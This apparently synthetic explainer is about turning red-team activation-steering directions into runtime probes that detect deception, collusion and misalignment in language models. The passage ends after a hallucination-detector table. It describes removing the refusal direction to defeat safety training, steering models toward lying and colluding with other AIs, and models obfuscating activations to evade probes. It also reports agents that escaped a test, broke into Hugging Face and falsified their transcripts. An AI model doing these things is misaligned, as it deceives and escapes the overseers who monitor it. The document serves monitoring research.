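# Turning red-team steering directions into runtime monitors for dangerous intent

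## Steering, probing and the proposal to turn one into the other

Activation steering and activation probing both use a large language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Steering changes the activations to change how the model behaves. Probing uses them, unchanged, to classify what the model is doing. Both techniques rely on a direction in the space of activations, and researchers often use the same direction for both.

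Safety testers use steering as an attack. They look for directions that push a model into lying, helping with harmful requests or colluding with other AI systems, to learn what an attacker could make it do. The proposal is to reuse these directions as probes on the deployed model, which would raise an alarm when the model's activations move in one of those directions without steering.

### Activations, layers and directions

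A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a chain of functions. An embedding turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and a series of blocks then computes new lists from the old, layer by layer. Each list, for one token at one layer, is called an activation. A readout turns the last activations into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

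Each layer adds to the list it receives rather than replacing it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part, the feed-forward network, works on each token's list separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) accordingly defines the activation after a given layer as the token's embedding plus the output of every attention and feed-forward block so far. Steering is possible because somebody with access to the running model can add a vector of their own to this sum, and the later layers will process it along with everything else.

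An activation of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Similarly, an activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Steering and probing both rely on the working assumption that a property such as honesty corresponds, at least roughly, to how far the activation lies along one such arrow, though nothing in a model's design guarantees this. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), early work on honesty, harmlessness and refusal encouraged the idea, but later work dampened the optimism because steering works better for some concepts than for others.

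The simplest way to find a direction is the mean difference, which means averaging the activations over examples with the property and over examples without it, then subtracting one average from the other. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses a typical version. For each behaviour, the researchers took 20 questions and ten system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), five positive for the behaviour and five negative. They sampled five answers for every pairing of question and prompt, which gave 500 answers in each group before filtering. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in each group, and subtracted. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes a direction built from far fewer examples, using a single question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no.

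Subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share. Both groups in the larger recipe answer the same questions in the same language, so topic and grammar should cancel out. The resulting direction captures every average difference that remains, including unintended ones, such as the prompts that ask for deception being longer or all containing the word "lie".

### One vector, two operations

Steering replaces the activation h with h + a·v, where v is the direction and the number a sets the strength and sign of the push. Sadeghi and Becker scale v to length one and then scale the push to the length of h, so that a strength of 0.1 always means a push one tenth as long as the activation. Beaglehole and colleagues compute a separate vector for each layer and add it at that layer at every token.

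Probing computes the score v·h, the dot product, by multiplying each number in v by the matching number in h and adding the results. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

A toy case with invented numbers shows both operations. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Two deceptive answers produce (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2), and two honest answers produce (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The mean difference is v = (3, 1), so an activation (x, y) scores 3x + y. The honest answers score 5 and 3, and the deceptive answers score 10 and 18. A threshold of 9, halfway between the two groups' average scores, separates them.

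A new answer has the activation h = (2, 1). It scores 7, so there is no alarm. A tester who steers with a = 1 moves the activation to (5, 2), close to the deceptive examples, and the later layers compute from this new activation. The score is now 17.

That jump of 10 is the squared length of v (3² + 1²), and it follows from the algebra alone:

v·(h + a·v) = v·h + a‖v‖²

Steering a model along a vector v raises the score along v at that layer, whatever v represents, even if v is random. An alarm on a model steered with v is therefore no evidence that the probe works, and that evidence has to come from unsteered models.

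The toy case also shows that a probe can give very different activations the same score. The activations (4, 0) and (2, 6), for example, both score 12. If the second coordinate tracked talk of crime, a harmless summary of a detective novel might produce the activation (2, 6) and set off the alarm.

Probe directions can also come from methods other than the plain mean difference. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual baseline as logistic regression, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in one layer's activations. A covariance-adjusted probe starts from the mean difference and corrects it for how widely the activations scatter within each group. All three probes compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a threshold, which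 takes very little computation compared with producing a token.

### How to score a monitor

The threshold sets the balance between missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 harmless cases and 60 of 100 dangerous ones. Its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless cases it flags, is 1%, and its recall, the share of dangerous cases it flags, is 60%. Raising the threshold can reduce either rate but never increase it, and lowering the threshold does the reverse.

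When researchers want a measure that does not depend on any one threshold, they usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. In the toy case, every deceptive answer scores higher than every honest one, so the AUROC is 1.

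A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. Suppose that of 1,000 harmless cases, 980 score below every dangerous case and 20 score above every dangerous case. A random dangerous case then outscores a random harmless one 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. But if the developer can tolerate an FPR of only 1%, or ten false alarms, the threshold has to fall among the scores of those 20 harmless cases, above every dangerous case, and recall is zero. The 20 would probably be hard negatives, harmless cases that closely resemble dangerous ones, such as a novelist plotting a fraud or a security instructor explaining a break-in.

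Recall can fall steeply even without such outliers. Suppose the scores of harmless and dangerous cases form two bell curves of equal width, an idealisation that Sadeghi and Becker also use in their theory, with the dangerous peak d standard deviations above the harmless one. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. Recall at a given FPR is Φ(d − z), where z is how many standard deviations the threshold for that FPR lies above the harmless peak. At an AUROC of 0.95, the peaks are 2.33 standard deviations apart. The threshold for an FPR of 1% is also 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless peak, so it falls at the dangerous peak and the monitor misses half of the dangerous cases.

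| AUROC | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% | 33% |

The right-hand columns matter because nearly all of a deployed model's traffic is harmless. A false positive rate (FPR) of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges.

### Red-teaming by steering

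Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does. Most red-teamers of language models use prompts. Others use steering, in which they compute a direction, add it to the activations during a test and record what the model does. A model that refuses every harmful request in ordinary testing may still comply when a tester pushes its activations away from refusal, and the developer then learns that the model was already capable of the harmful behaviour.

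This requires white-box access, meaning the ability to read and change the model's activations as it runs. The developer has this access and can grant it to outside auditors. Anyone who runs a model with published weights on their own machine also has it, but a customer using a hosted chatbot does not.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) cites an argument by Casper and colleagues that audits without white-box access cannot be rigorous, but cautions that when a model misbehaves under steering, there may be no prompt that produces the same misbehaviour. This limits what an auditor can conclude from a successful steering attack about how the model behaves with ordinary users. Steering may also put a model into a state it would never reach by itself, in which case a monitor built to probe for that state would have nothing to detect.

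Red-team steering directions are attractive as monitors because they come with causal evidence. If a tester adds a direction and the model starts to deceive, the direction has at least some influence on the mechanism that produces deception. A probe trained on labelled text may instead detect anything that correlates with the label. The developer also already has the steering direction from the safety test.

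### Why developers want more than the text

Most monitoring of AI agents today relies on text. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), developers commonly have a second language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), or both.

Text monitors can be very useful. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's judgement that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the incident also showed that a monitored system can edit the text its monitor relies on. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the break-in, found that the agents had researched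 how to falsify their own transcripts and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful alterations, all of them small (cited in Henry, 2026).

The text may also be genuine and still uninformative. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Why we're working on white box control*, points out that a written chain of thought may not reflect the process that led to the answer, and that future models may reason in internal vectors without words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several leading laboratories and institutes, called the chance to read a model's reasoning promising but possibly fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, and names actions and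 activations as the other things to monitor.

Editing a transcript does not change the activations that produced it, and a model that stops writing out its reasoning still has activations. Developers have begun to use activations for monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a reviewing model and an investigative agent. This does not show whether directions from steering attacks would work well in such probes.

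### The argument in five claims

A red-team steering direction can work as a runtime monitor only if five claims all hold. Each claim can hold for one behaviour and fail for another, so a monitor that works for deception might not work for collusion. If only the first claim fails, a developer can still train a different direction purely for detection, but the other four claims must hold for that direction too.

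1. The direction that causes the behaviour also marks it when it arises unprompted. Steering shows that adding v produces deception. A monitor needs the converse, that a model which deceives with nobody steering it has moved along v. A model may have several internal routes to the same behaviour, and steering may open one that it never takes by itself.

2. What the direction marks is intent, and not the topic, the instruction or the situation. Intent here means a state of the model that leads it to pursue a harmful result. Testers often build directions from prompts that order the model to misbehave, and a probe that merely responds to such orders would miss a model that misbehaves without them. It would also raise alarms on people who discuss misbehaviour for good reasons.

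3. The direction carries over from test material to deployment. Test cases tend to be short and staged, while a deployed agent may work for hours through code, search results and messages from other agents. The scores of harmless activations may all drift upward in such surroundings, and then a threshold that suited the test cases is wrong even if the direction still ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones.

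4. The monitor catches enough at a tolerable FPR. How much is tolerable depends on what an alarm sets in motion. A developer who answers each alarm with a second automatic check can afford many more of them than one who blocks the user or calls in a human reviewer.

5. The monitor survives people and models that adapt to it. Users can search for wordings that get harmful help while keeping the score low. A developer who trains a model to avoid alarms may get a model that behaves no better and has learned to produce obfuscated activations, on which the monitor scores low although the thing it should detect is present.

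## What attacks by steering have found inside models

Researchers have found directions that make models collude with other AI systems, refuse or comply, lie, or misbehave in general. Each direction could be used to build a monitor. The researchers found them in different ways, which affects what a probe on each one would detect.

### Coordination with other AIs

Darm and Riccardi (2025), in *HSI*, looked for a direction that makes a model side with other AI systems against its safety training. They used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Their questions came from "Coordinating with other AIs", a set of 410 multiple-choice questions from Anthropic. One question is whether the model would hide another AI's repeated mistakes if that protected both of their livelihoods.

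Earlier researchers had tried to steer Llama 2 on these questions by changing a whole layer's activations, but its answers had mostly stayed in line with its safety training. Darm and Riccardi instead steered individual attention heads, many of which run in parallel in each layer. They first steered heads one at a time to find which ones changed the model's answers, then steered four of those together.

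They compared this with two earlier methods. One steers a whole layer, and the other trains a linear classifier on each head to tell coordinating answers from the rest, then steers the heads with the most accurate classifiers. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on examples of coordinating answers. GPT-4.5 scored open-ended answers out of 10 for willingness to put cooperation with another AI above ethical standards. On 28 answers that three people also scored, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the human average.

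| Method | Coordinating choice, multiple-choice test | Average open-ended score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18% | 0.24 |
| Whole-layer steering | 76% | 0.64 |
| Heads chosen by classifier accuracy | 42% | 0.54 |
| Heads chosen by the effect of intervening | 82% | 3.27 |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 3.01 |

Whole-layer steering usually got the model to pick the coordinating option but had little effect when the model had to write a full answer. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions would have greatly overestimated how well the steering worked. Even the best method averaged about a third of the maximum score.

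For monitoring, the most relevant result comes from the heads chosen by classifier accuracy. Their activations differed reliably between the two kinds of answer, yet steering them changed the model's open-ended answers very little. Darm and Riccardi suspect that the classifiers had learned superficial correlations. The two head-based methods also used different directions and strengths, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of heads. Still, the result suggests that a head can carry information about an answer without helping to produce it. A monitor that relies on such a head could fail once the superficial cue disappears.

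The successful direction also had a fault, which Darm and Riccardi measured with cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For individual questions, they compared the general coordination direction with the difference between a coordinating and a non-coordinating answer. Steering worked most reliably where the two were most similar. The similarity was negative at every head they reported for one question, which asked whether the model would always tell its creators the truth, even if another AI then had its goals recalibrated. On that question, steering the model further toward "coordination" made it more likely to tell the truth.

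The same fault would affect a probe. Let c be the activation for the coordinating answer, n the activation for the other answer and v the general direction. The difference between their scores is

v·c − v·n = v·(c − n)

which is negative whenever c − n points away from v. On that question, a probe along v would give the coordinating answer the lower score.

Darm and Riccardi did not test their direction as a monitor, and no later study appears to have done so. The closest later work, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), is about probes for collusion among several agents.

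### Refusal

The best-known steering direction controls refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with published weights and up to 72 billion parameters. They computed the direction as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they removed this direction from a model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones; for example, one model replied that information about the health benefits of yoga could be dangerous.

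This attack removes the direction, so a monitor cannot treat movement along it as a sign that the model is misbehaving. Developers of defences instead treat a high score along it as a sign that the model has detected a harmful request. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) sets its threshold two standard deviations above the average score of benign prompts and predicts that about 97.5% of them will be unaffected. The other 2.5% would be 25,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. *AlignTree* (2025) feeds the score and other features of the activations into a classifier that combines many decision trees.

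These systems show that a direction from a steering attack can become part of a working detector. But they detect harmful requests, and a model that recognises a dangerous request and declines it has no harmful intent. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for refusing a request and for recognising it as harmful. Under some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training, the model stopped refusing while its activations still represented the request as harmful. A monitor for harmful requests would therefore do better to use the harmfulness direction, especially since an attacker who removes the refusal direction also removes the signal that a refusal probe needs.

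There may also be more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 from sets of prompts covering different reasons for refusal, such as danger, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

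Two directions that steer a model to the same behaviour may give different results as probes. The later layers can turn different pushes into the same behaviour, but a probe's score depends only on the activation and the chosen direction. If the two directions are at right angles, an activation can score high on one and zero on the other, so a tester who has found only one of them may build a probe that misses activations along the other.

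### Deception

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, derived deception vectors from QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They questioned it about true and false statements on subjects such as cities, animals and inventions. When the system prompt threatened the model with deletion if it told the truth, it lied at least 60% of the time on every subject. For each of 400 statements, the researchers subtracted the model's activation under a neutral prompt with no threat from its activation under the threatening prompt. They then took the first principal component of these differences, the axis along which the differences vary most.

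The resulting vectors detected deception with 89% accuracy, and steering with them also caused it. Under a third prompt, which told the model that it could choose to lie or be honest, steering raised the rate of lying from zero to 40% and the share of answers that broke the required format from zero to 8%.

The reuse proposal needs vectors that both produce lies and detect them. This method appears to yield them, but its detection test could not distinguish lying from the presence of a threat. The test used the threatening prompt and the prompt that left the choice open. The unsteered model lied only under the threatening prompt, so a probe that responded only to the threat would have done well. The researchers also took the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason about its answer.

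The steering result is open to a similar doubt, because steering may have changed how the model interpreted its instructions without giving it any aim of its own to deceive. In one example, the steered model reasoned that the user wanted it to lie, and so it lied. In other steered answers, the written reasoning reached an honest answer, but the model then gave a false one. A monitor that read only the reasoning could have missed the lie, which supports the case for monitoring activations.

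In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues assigned the model roles with something to hide, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband, and had another model score its answers for deception from 0 to 1. Without steering, the model was already deceptive, averaging 0.70. Steering toward honesty lowered the average to 0.59, and steering the other way raised it to 0.83, both moderate changes.

### A shared misalignment direction

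Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful datasets developed very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. They could make models misbehave by adding such a direction and reduce misbehaviour by removing it.

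If this held in general, a developer could use the direction to build one probe that detects misalignment, without knowing which part of the training had caused it.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the similarity depends on the format of the training data. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. In another model, rewriting the medical advice as computer code, with the content unchanged, produced a direction whose similarity to the original was only 0.46.

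The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 4.48% of test questions. Removing that model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Since removing a direction from another model can have the opposite of the intended effect, developers have little reason to trust such a direction in a probe.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the misalignment direction predicts how harmful an answer will be, which is close to a test of monitoring. They varied the harmfulness of the answers by paraphrasing eight questions or adding random tokens to them. Across six combinations of model and type of change, the correlation between the score along the misalignment direction and the harmfulness of the answer ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction fitted specifically to predict harmfulness did better in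 all six cases, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. The misalignment direction carried some information about harmfulness, but a developer who wanted to predict it would have done better to train a direction for that purpose.

### One vector for steering and monitoring

Beaglehole and colleagues, whose method *Science* published in 2026, extracted vectors for hundreds of concepts. They used them both to expose vulnerabilities by steering and to build monitors for toxic content and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). These monitors were more accurate than language models that judged the text directly. The team concluded that models "know more than they express in responses", according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

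*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of direction on 11 concepts and four models. Directions taken from probes classified prompts with 93% to 97% accuracy, averaged over layers. Directions learned by fine-tuning steered the models well but reached only 68% to 74%, hardly better than random directions at about 66% to 68%. So a direction can be good at changing a model's behaviour but nearly useless for detecting the concept behind it.

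The probe directions achieved their high accuracy on fairly easy tests. One task was to distinguish prompts asking for C++ code from prompts asking for Python. At the best layer for each task, even a random direction averaged 87% to 95% accuracy. An unstated intention in the middle of a long task is likely to be much harder to detect than something the prompt mentions.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, came closer to a runtime monitor for misbehaviour. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user then asked about it. In each scenario, they told the model to report truthfully in one system prompt and to deflect in another. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on the activations from the two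 sets of answers. The classifier's direction was close to the difference between the two sets' mean activations.

The system scores every token along this direction and pushes the activation toward honesty only when the score falls on the dishonest side of a threshold. It thus uses the same vector to decide when to intervene and to make the correction. The direction also worked outside the scenarios that produced it. It reduced deception in a multi-agent version of the game *Among Us*, doubled the rate at which investigators discovered hidden behaviours in specially trained models, and restored honesty in a model with emergent misalignment.

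These are some of the most encouraging results for reuse, because several of the test models were dishonest for reasons other than an instruction to lie. However, Herbster and colleagues measured the quality of the corrected answers, which is weak evidence of how often the threshold was right. Pushing every token toward honesty, without a detector, also restored much of the model's honesty. The selective system preserved general abilities better, which suggests that it left many harmless tokens alone. But an unnecessary push toward honesty may do almost no harm, while the same mistake in a monitor would raise a false alarm and take up a reviewer's time.

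### The case for reuse

The main argument for reusing steering directions in monitors is that experiments have shown these directions affect the model's behavior, a test that many superficial cues would fail. For a monitor, removing a direction provides better evidence than adding one. If removing a direction stops lies that the model would otherwise have told, those lies depended on the direction, so it must have been present for a monitor to detect. Adding a direction may produce lies even though the model has other ways to lie. Both kinds of experiment have been done for the refusal direction and, within a single model, for the misalignment direction. Darm and Riccardi's main results come from adding a direction, so they don't establish that a model's activations must move along that direction when it colludes without steering.

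Testers can also use steering to produce examples of behaviour that is rarely observed. Developers can collect plenty of harmful requests, but they have few real cases of a model colluding with another AI. Darm and Riccardi used their steering method to generate the 100 coordinating answers on which they fine-tuned the copy of Llama 2. That copy then scored 3.01 on open-ended questions without steering, so the artificial examples were good enough to teach the behaviour.

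The fine-tuned copy could also help test a monitor, since it is in effect a model organism, a model deliberately trained with a known flaw so that researchers can try out detectors on it. A probe along the original steering direction should score high when this copy coordinates on its own. A low score would mean the direction had failed a fairly easy test, because the copy learned from answers that the same direction had produced.

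Running a probe adds very little computation. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations for each token, while a probe on one layer with 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000, less than a millionth as many. Monitoring with a second language model requires running that model over the text as well. A developer could therefore run dozens of probes on every token of every conversation, including traffic that would be too expensive to review in any other way.

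However, a successful attack is good causal evidence about a direction only if random directions fail under the same conditions. Hsu and colleagues developed a form of steering in which a small trained component adjusts the steering strength for each input. With this method, random directions steered three of the four models successfully 63% to 72% of the time, compared with 84% to 88% for directions from probes. With a fixed strength, random directions succeeded only 25% to 36% of the time, so the trained component evidently accounted for much of their success.

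### Uneven effects across behaviours and examples

A direction that steers well on average can still fail on many individual examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of language models, using the same Llama 2 model as Darm and Riccardi. Steering worked reliably for some behaviours and poorly for others. Earlier studies had found the same, as well as individual examples on which steering had no effect or the opposite of the intended effect.

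Braun identified two signs of a reliable steering vector. The first is that the difference between activations with and without the behaviour points in a similar direction across pairs of training examples. The second is that the activations with the behaviour are well separated from those without it along the vector. Where the two groups overlap, the behaviour probably does not correspond to a single direction in that layer, and averaging the examples produces a vector that suits only some of them.

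Both signs also matter for detection. When the individual differences point in different directions, some may point away from the average, as in Darm and Riccardi's question about telling creators the truth, and a probe will rank those cases backwards. When the two groups overlap along the vector, no threshold can separate them. For these behaviours, poor steering suggests that a probe on the same vector may also perform poorly.

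Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and found no such relationship between separation and steering success. The correlation was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero. The two studies may have measured different things. Bas and Novak used the gap between the positive and negative averages, while Braun's measures of separation included one that also accounts for how widely the examples scatter around those averages, since a large gap is of little use if the scatter is even larger. Bas and Novak also scored open-ended answers, while Braun used multiple-choice questions, and Darm and Riccardi's results show that those two tests can give very different results.

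Bas and Novak's results are more favourable for the behaviours that concern safety testers. Their scores, out of 100, measure how strongly a model's answers showed the target behaviour. Steering toward misaligned behaviours, such as deception and manipulation, scored 71.3, slightly above the 69.4 for prompting the same model to behave that way. For imitations of public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Misaligned behaviours may therefore be among the better candidates for capture by a single direction.

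But steering also damaged the answers. Averaged over all 50 behaviours, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and steered models often lost track of the question. A model that deceives or colludes without steering during real work would presumably stay coherent and on topic, so its activations may differ considerably from those of a steered model. A developer who uses steered examples to set a monitor's alarm threshold could set it far too high, because steering itself inflates the monitor's scores.

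## Whether the direction that steers a model best also detects best

A steering direction has to change the activation so that later layers produce the behaviour, whereas a probe direction has to separate dangerous activations from harmless ones despite everything else that varies among them. The first of the five claims, that the direction that causes a behaviour also detects it, holds only to the extent that one direction can do both.

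### Why the two can differ

The mean difference, Δμ, is the average dangerous activation minus the average harmless one. Adding it to the average harmless activation gives the average dangerous one, which is a good reason to steer with it. But Δμ doesn't reflect how widely individual activations scatter around those averages, and that scatter affects every score a probe produces.

A covariance matrix, Σ, describes the scatter. It has one row and one column for each coordinate of the activation. The diagonal entries are the variances (squared standard deviations) of single coordinates, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. Suppose harmless and dangerous activations scatter in the same way, so that one Σ serves for both. A probe along a direction w then gives the two groups average scores that differ by w·Δμ, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation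 of √(wᵀΣw). The gap between the groups, in standard deviations, is

d(w) = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

This is the same d that determines AUROC and recall when the scores form two bell curves of equal width.

Doubling the length of w doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction, so only the direction of w matters. We can therefore hold the standard deviation at 1 and look for the largest gap. At the best w, no tiny change that keeps the standard deviation at 1 can widen the gap, which is true only if Σw is a multiple of Δμ. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives the best direction:

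w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

This is the covariance-adjusted direction, also called Fisher's linear discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker note that if both groups follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same Σ, no other score separates them with a higher AUROC.

An invented two-coordinate example shows how much the adjustment can matter. Let Δμ = (3, 2), and let the coordinates vary independently with variances of 9 and 1. The first coordinate has the larger gap, but its standard deviation is 3, so the groups are only one standard deviation apart on it, compared with two on the second coordinate.

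A probe along the mean difference (3, 2) produces a gap of 3×3 + 2×2 = 13 and a standard deviation of √(9×9 + 4×1) ≈ 9.2, so d is 1.41. Its AUROC is 0.84, and at an FPR of 1% it catches 18% of dangerous cases. The adjustment divides each gap by the variance of its coordinate, which gives the direction (1/3, 2). The gap is then 5 and the standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.24, so d is 2.24. The AUROC rises to 0.94, and at the same FPR the probe catches 46% of dangerous cases, two and a half times as many, using the same activations. Even a probe that ignored the first coordinate would beat the mean difference, catching 37%.

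The opposite choice could work better for steering. Suppose the later layers produce the behaviour only when both coordinates reach the dangerous average. A push along (1/3, 2) that is just large enough to bring the second coordinate to that average moves the first only a ninth of the way.

The adjustment can also give weight to a coordinate on which the groups do not differ. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the groups' averages differ by 1 on the first and by 0 on the second. The second coordinate is useful for measuring the noise in the first. The best detector, (1, −0.9), subtracts that noise and raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95. It makes little sense as a steering direction because it pushes the second coordinate away from an average that both groups share.

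Between the two directions lies a whole family:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to the variance of every coordinate. At λ = 0, the adjustment is complete. As λ grows, the added variance outweighs the real differences in variance between coordinates, and the direction approaches the plain mean difference. In the first example, the family of directions is as follows.

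| λ | Direction, scaled so that the second number is 1 | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.17, 1) | 0.94 | 46% |
| 1 | (0.30, 1) | 0.94 | 43% |
| 5 | (0.64, 1) | 0.90 | 30% |
| 50 | (1.30, 1) | 0.85 | 19% |
| Very large | (1.50, 1) | 0.84 | 18% |

### Measurements along the family

Sadeghi and Becker measured how well each direction in this family works as a probe and how well it steers, for truthfulness and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions. For sentiment, they used 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. They computed the directions from half of the data and tested them on the other half. They measured steering by the change in how strongly the model favoured a true answer over the best false one, or positive words over negative ones.

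Stronger steering has a larger effect but also disrupts the model more. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker measured each direction's steering effect at the strength where it changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount as the others.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe and the best steering direction were different. Probing worked best with λ between about one and three times the average variance per coordinate. Steering worked best much nearer the mean difference, with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal variance, recall at a 1% FPR would be 56% to 72% for the best probes and 2% to 28% for the mean difference.

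They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detection directions were, and in 55 of those the two ranges did not overlap. The one exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. The result also held when the probe and the steering test used matching texts, and in the four cases where steering by rotating the activation, instead of adding to it, could reach the same side effect.

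For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference, Δμ. A simple model, in which only the part of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour, explains most of this gap. In this model, much of a push along a probe direction has no effect on the behaviour, because the direction has low cosine similarity with Δμ. Holding the side effect constant allows a somewhat harder push along the probe direction, but not enough to close the gap. The model correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations.

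The results for sentiment were less clear. In the main test, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and some directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. With matching texts, that gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. So the best steering direction depends on the concept, the layer and the text, and is not always exactly the mean difference.

The results for Gemma most clearly show the risk of reusing a steering direction as a monitor. Steering along the mean-difference direction changed the model's behaviour, but that direction had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. A red team could have found it, shown that it steers the model, and installed it as a monitor that did little better than guessing.

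Sadeghi and Becker also asked whether directions carry over from one model to another. Activations in different models have different coordinates, so they fitted linear maps between each pair of models on neutral text. A steering direction is a displacement, and they sent it forward through the map. A probe is a rule for scoring, so they went the other way: they mapped the second model's activation back into the first model and scored it with the first model's probe. In symbols, with M as the map back from model B to model A,

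w_A·(M h_B) = (Mᵀw_A)·h_B

so the transferred probe is the vector Mᵀw_A.

Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The probes' lead is uncertain, partly because AUROC has a ceiling of 1, which hides losses near the top. When measured by d instead, the probes kept 65% to 79% and led in only nine comparisons. Nine of the 12 pairs were also inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. The results suggest that a developer who replaces a model every few months could use an old probe as a stopgap while collecting new activations, but the probe would need a new threshold.

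Truthfulness and sentiment are much simpler than an intention to deceive. The split between detecting and steering was also less clear for a third concept in the same study, questions that the model could not answer. There, the best probe steered Qwen and Gemma toward "I don't know" about as well as the mean difference did.

### Other evidence that reading and steering come apart

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared detectors directly on three models and three datasets of factual and hallucinated text.

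| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain mean difference | 0.834 |
| Covariance-adjusted direction, partial adjustment | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| The same logistic regression after full whitening | 0.790 |

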